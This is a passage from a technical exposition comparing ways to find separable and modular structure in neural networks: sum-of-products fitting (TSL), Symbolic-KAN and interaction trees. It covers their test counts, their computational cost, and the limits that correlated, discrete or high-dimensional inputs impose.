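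The California data show why one product is often not enough. In the first stage of TSL, the longitude factor peaks near Los Angeles and San Francisco, and the latitude factor peaks near the Bay Area. Their product is therefore also high in the inland desert where the longitude of Los Angeles meets the latitude of the Bay Area. The second stage subtracts this false peak.

Sums of products and interaction trees capture different kinds of simplicity. For any d other than 0, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + d·x₁x₃ is a sum of three products, and a weak interaction adds only a term with a small coefficient. An interaction tree cannot show this structure. It can show the structure of √(x₁² + x₂²), which has generalized separability but does not equal any finite sum of products.

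### Choosing the form in advance

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, also fix a network's structure during training. They argue that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as hard to understand as an MLP, even if every curve in it is simple. In their network, each unit applies functions from a fixed library, such as x², sin x and eˣ, to weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Each unit starts training with a mixture of all the functions and gradually narrows to one function of one weighted sum. The program can also remove units that contribute little.

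For the target x², the network kept the function x in its first layer and x² in its second, with a relative error of 0.001%. A harder target was

sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4cos(5x)

The network selected sine, cosine and 1/(1 + x²), all of which appear in the formula, and had an error of 0.8%. But it also kept an x² and two more sines, so it approximates the formula instead of reproducing it.

These two targets have only one input each, so they contain no groups of inputs. With several inputs, each weighted sum could mix all of them, and the training loss has no term that pushes the weights toward zero. The method thus selects functions but does not ensure that the inputs fall into separate groups.

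The main objection to direct fitting is that the user must choose the form before knowing which form suits the data. Symbolic-KAN can select only functions in its library, and TSL must use products. With an ordinary network, the user can first fit whatever relationship the data contain and then test the network for structure.

Liu and Hiabu can argue that sums of products are flexible because they prove that, for functions whose mixed derivatives are not too large, the approximation error falls at least as fast as 1/√r, where r is the number of products. Halving this bound takes four times as many products, so an accurate model may have too many terms to read. The condition on mixed derivatives also covers the derivative with respect to all the inputs at once, so it becomes more restrictive as the number of inputs grows.

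Probing a network also means choosing a form, because the tree converter can find only modules that output a single number and do not share inputs. If the data lack such modules, the converter should return a flat tree, whereas a model fitted directly would have a larger error or need more terms. The user can at least see from the larger error how much accuracy is lost by choosing that form.

### The cost of testing more inputs

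Greedy merging avoids testing every possible group, but it still needs many tests. The table counts these tests for n inputs, excluding single inputs and the full set, which pass automatically.

| What the program tests | Formula | 10 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible group | 2ⁿ − n − 2 | 1,012 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Every group of two or three inputs, as in AI Feynman 2.0 | (n³ − n)/6 | 165 | 166,650 |
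| Greedy merging when no pair passes | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Greedy merging when each round joins only two groups | (n³ − n)/6 − 1 | 164 | 166,649 |

These are all symmetry tests. Labelling the modules takes more computation. For a module that joins k inputs with the remaining n − k, the program examines a ratio of slopes for each of the k(n − k) pairs with one input from each group. If the root divides the inputs in half, there are 25 ratios for 10 inputs and 2,500 for 100.

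Any two inputs in a complete tree meet at exactly one module, so labelling all the modules takes n(n − 1)/2 ratios, whatever the tree's shape. That is 45 ratios for 10 inputs and 4,950 for 100. The program needs the Hessian of the logarithm of each ratio at every sample point. With 100 sample points, 10 inputs require 4,500 Hessians of 100 entries each, or 450,000 entries in total, while 100 inputs require 495,000 Hessians of 10,000 entries each, or about 5 billion entries.

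Testing only for sums takes much less computation. With 100 rectangles for each pair of inputs, the four-corner test evaluates a 100-input network about 2 million times. TSL scales even better, since its training time is proportional to the number of inputs if the other settings stay the same.

Each additional test takes computing time and adds another chance of error. If each test were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 45 tests would be right about 64% of the time, but with 4,950 tests we would expect about 50 mistakes. The largest tree in *KAN 2.0* has eight inputs and comes from an exact formula, and the trained networks converted in the paper have only three or four inputs. A correct tree for a network with 100 inputs would therefore go far beyond the published examples.

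### Correlated, discrete and high-dimensional inputs

When inputs are correlated, the data may not determine whether a function is separable. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in the data. Then |x₁ + x₂| equals |x₁| + |x₂| at every data point, although only the second is a sum of one-variable functions. The two differ when the signs are opposite. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for example, they equal 0 and 2. A four-corner test that uses such a point measures how the network extrapolates, so it may give different results for two networks that fit the data equally well.

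Directly fitted models have the same problem. Liu and Hiabu consider data that fill two squares, one where both inputs are negative and one where both are positive. Within one square, a model can double the factor for x₁ and halve the factor for x₂ without changing any prediction for the data, so the curves are not unique even though the predictions are. Noise has a similar effect. When Liu and Hiabu refitted the same stage to resampled data, they obtained two distinct sets of curves.

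Discrete inputs rule out derivatives, as the majority-voting task showed. The four-corner test still works for sums if the network is accurate at all four combinations of values. TSL's step functions do not need derivatives either. Liu and Hiabu applied TSL to bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day.

None of the works discussed here draws an interaction tree for a language or vision model. One obstacle is size. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and about 11 billion pairs, so even the first round of greedy merging would be impractical.

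The structure of these models also fits a tree poorly. Danhofer and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, a common design for images, is compositionally sparse because each filter sees only a small patch. But the network has two features that an interaction tree doesn't allow. Its patches usually overlap, and each patch passes on many numbers because the network applies many filters to it.

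In language models, the relevant inputs change from one text to the next. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that transformers learn to attend to a few words at a time, depending on the text. They cite an analysis in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas and then Austin. This computation is modular, with Texas as the intermediate result. The words at the same positions in another sentence might not be connected this way, so a single tree over word positions could not describe both sentences.
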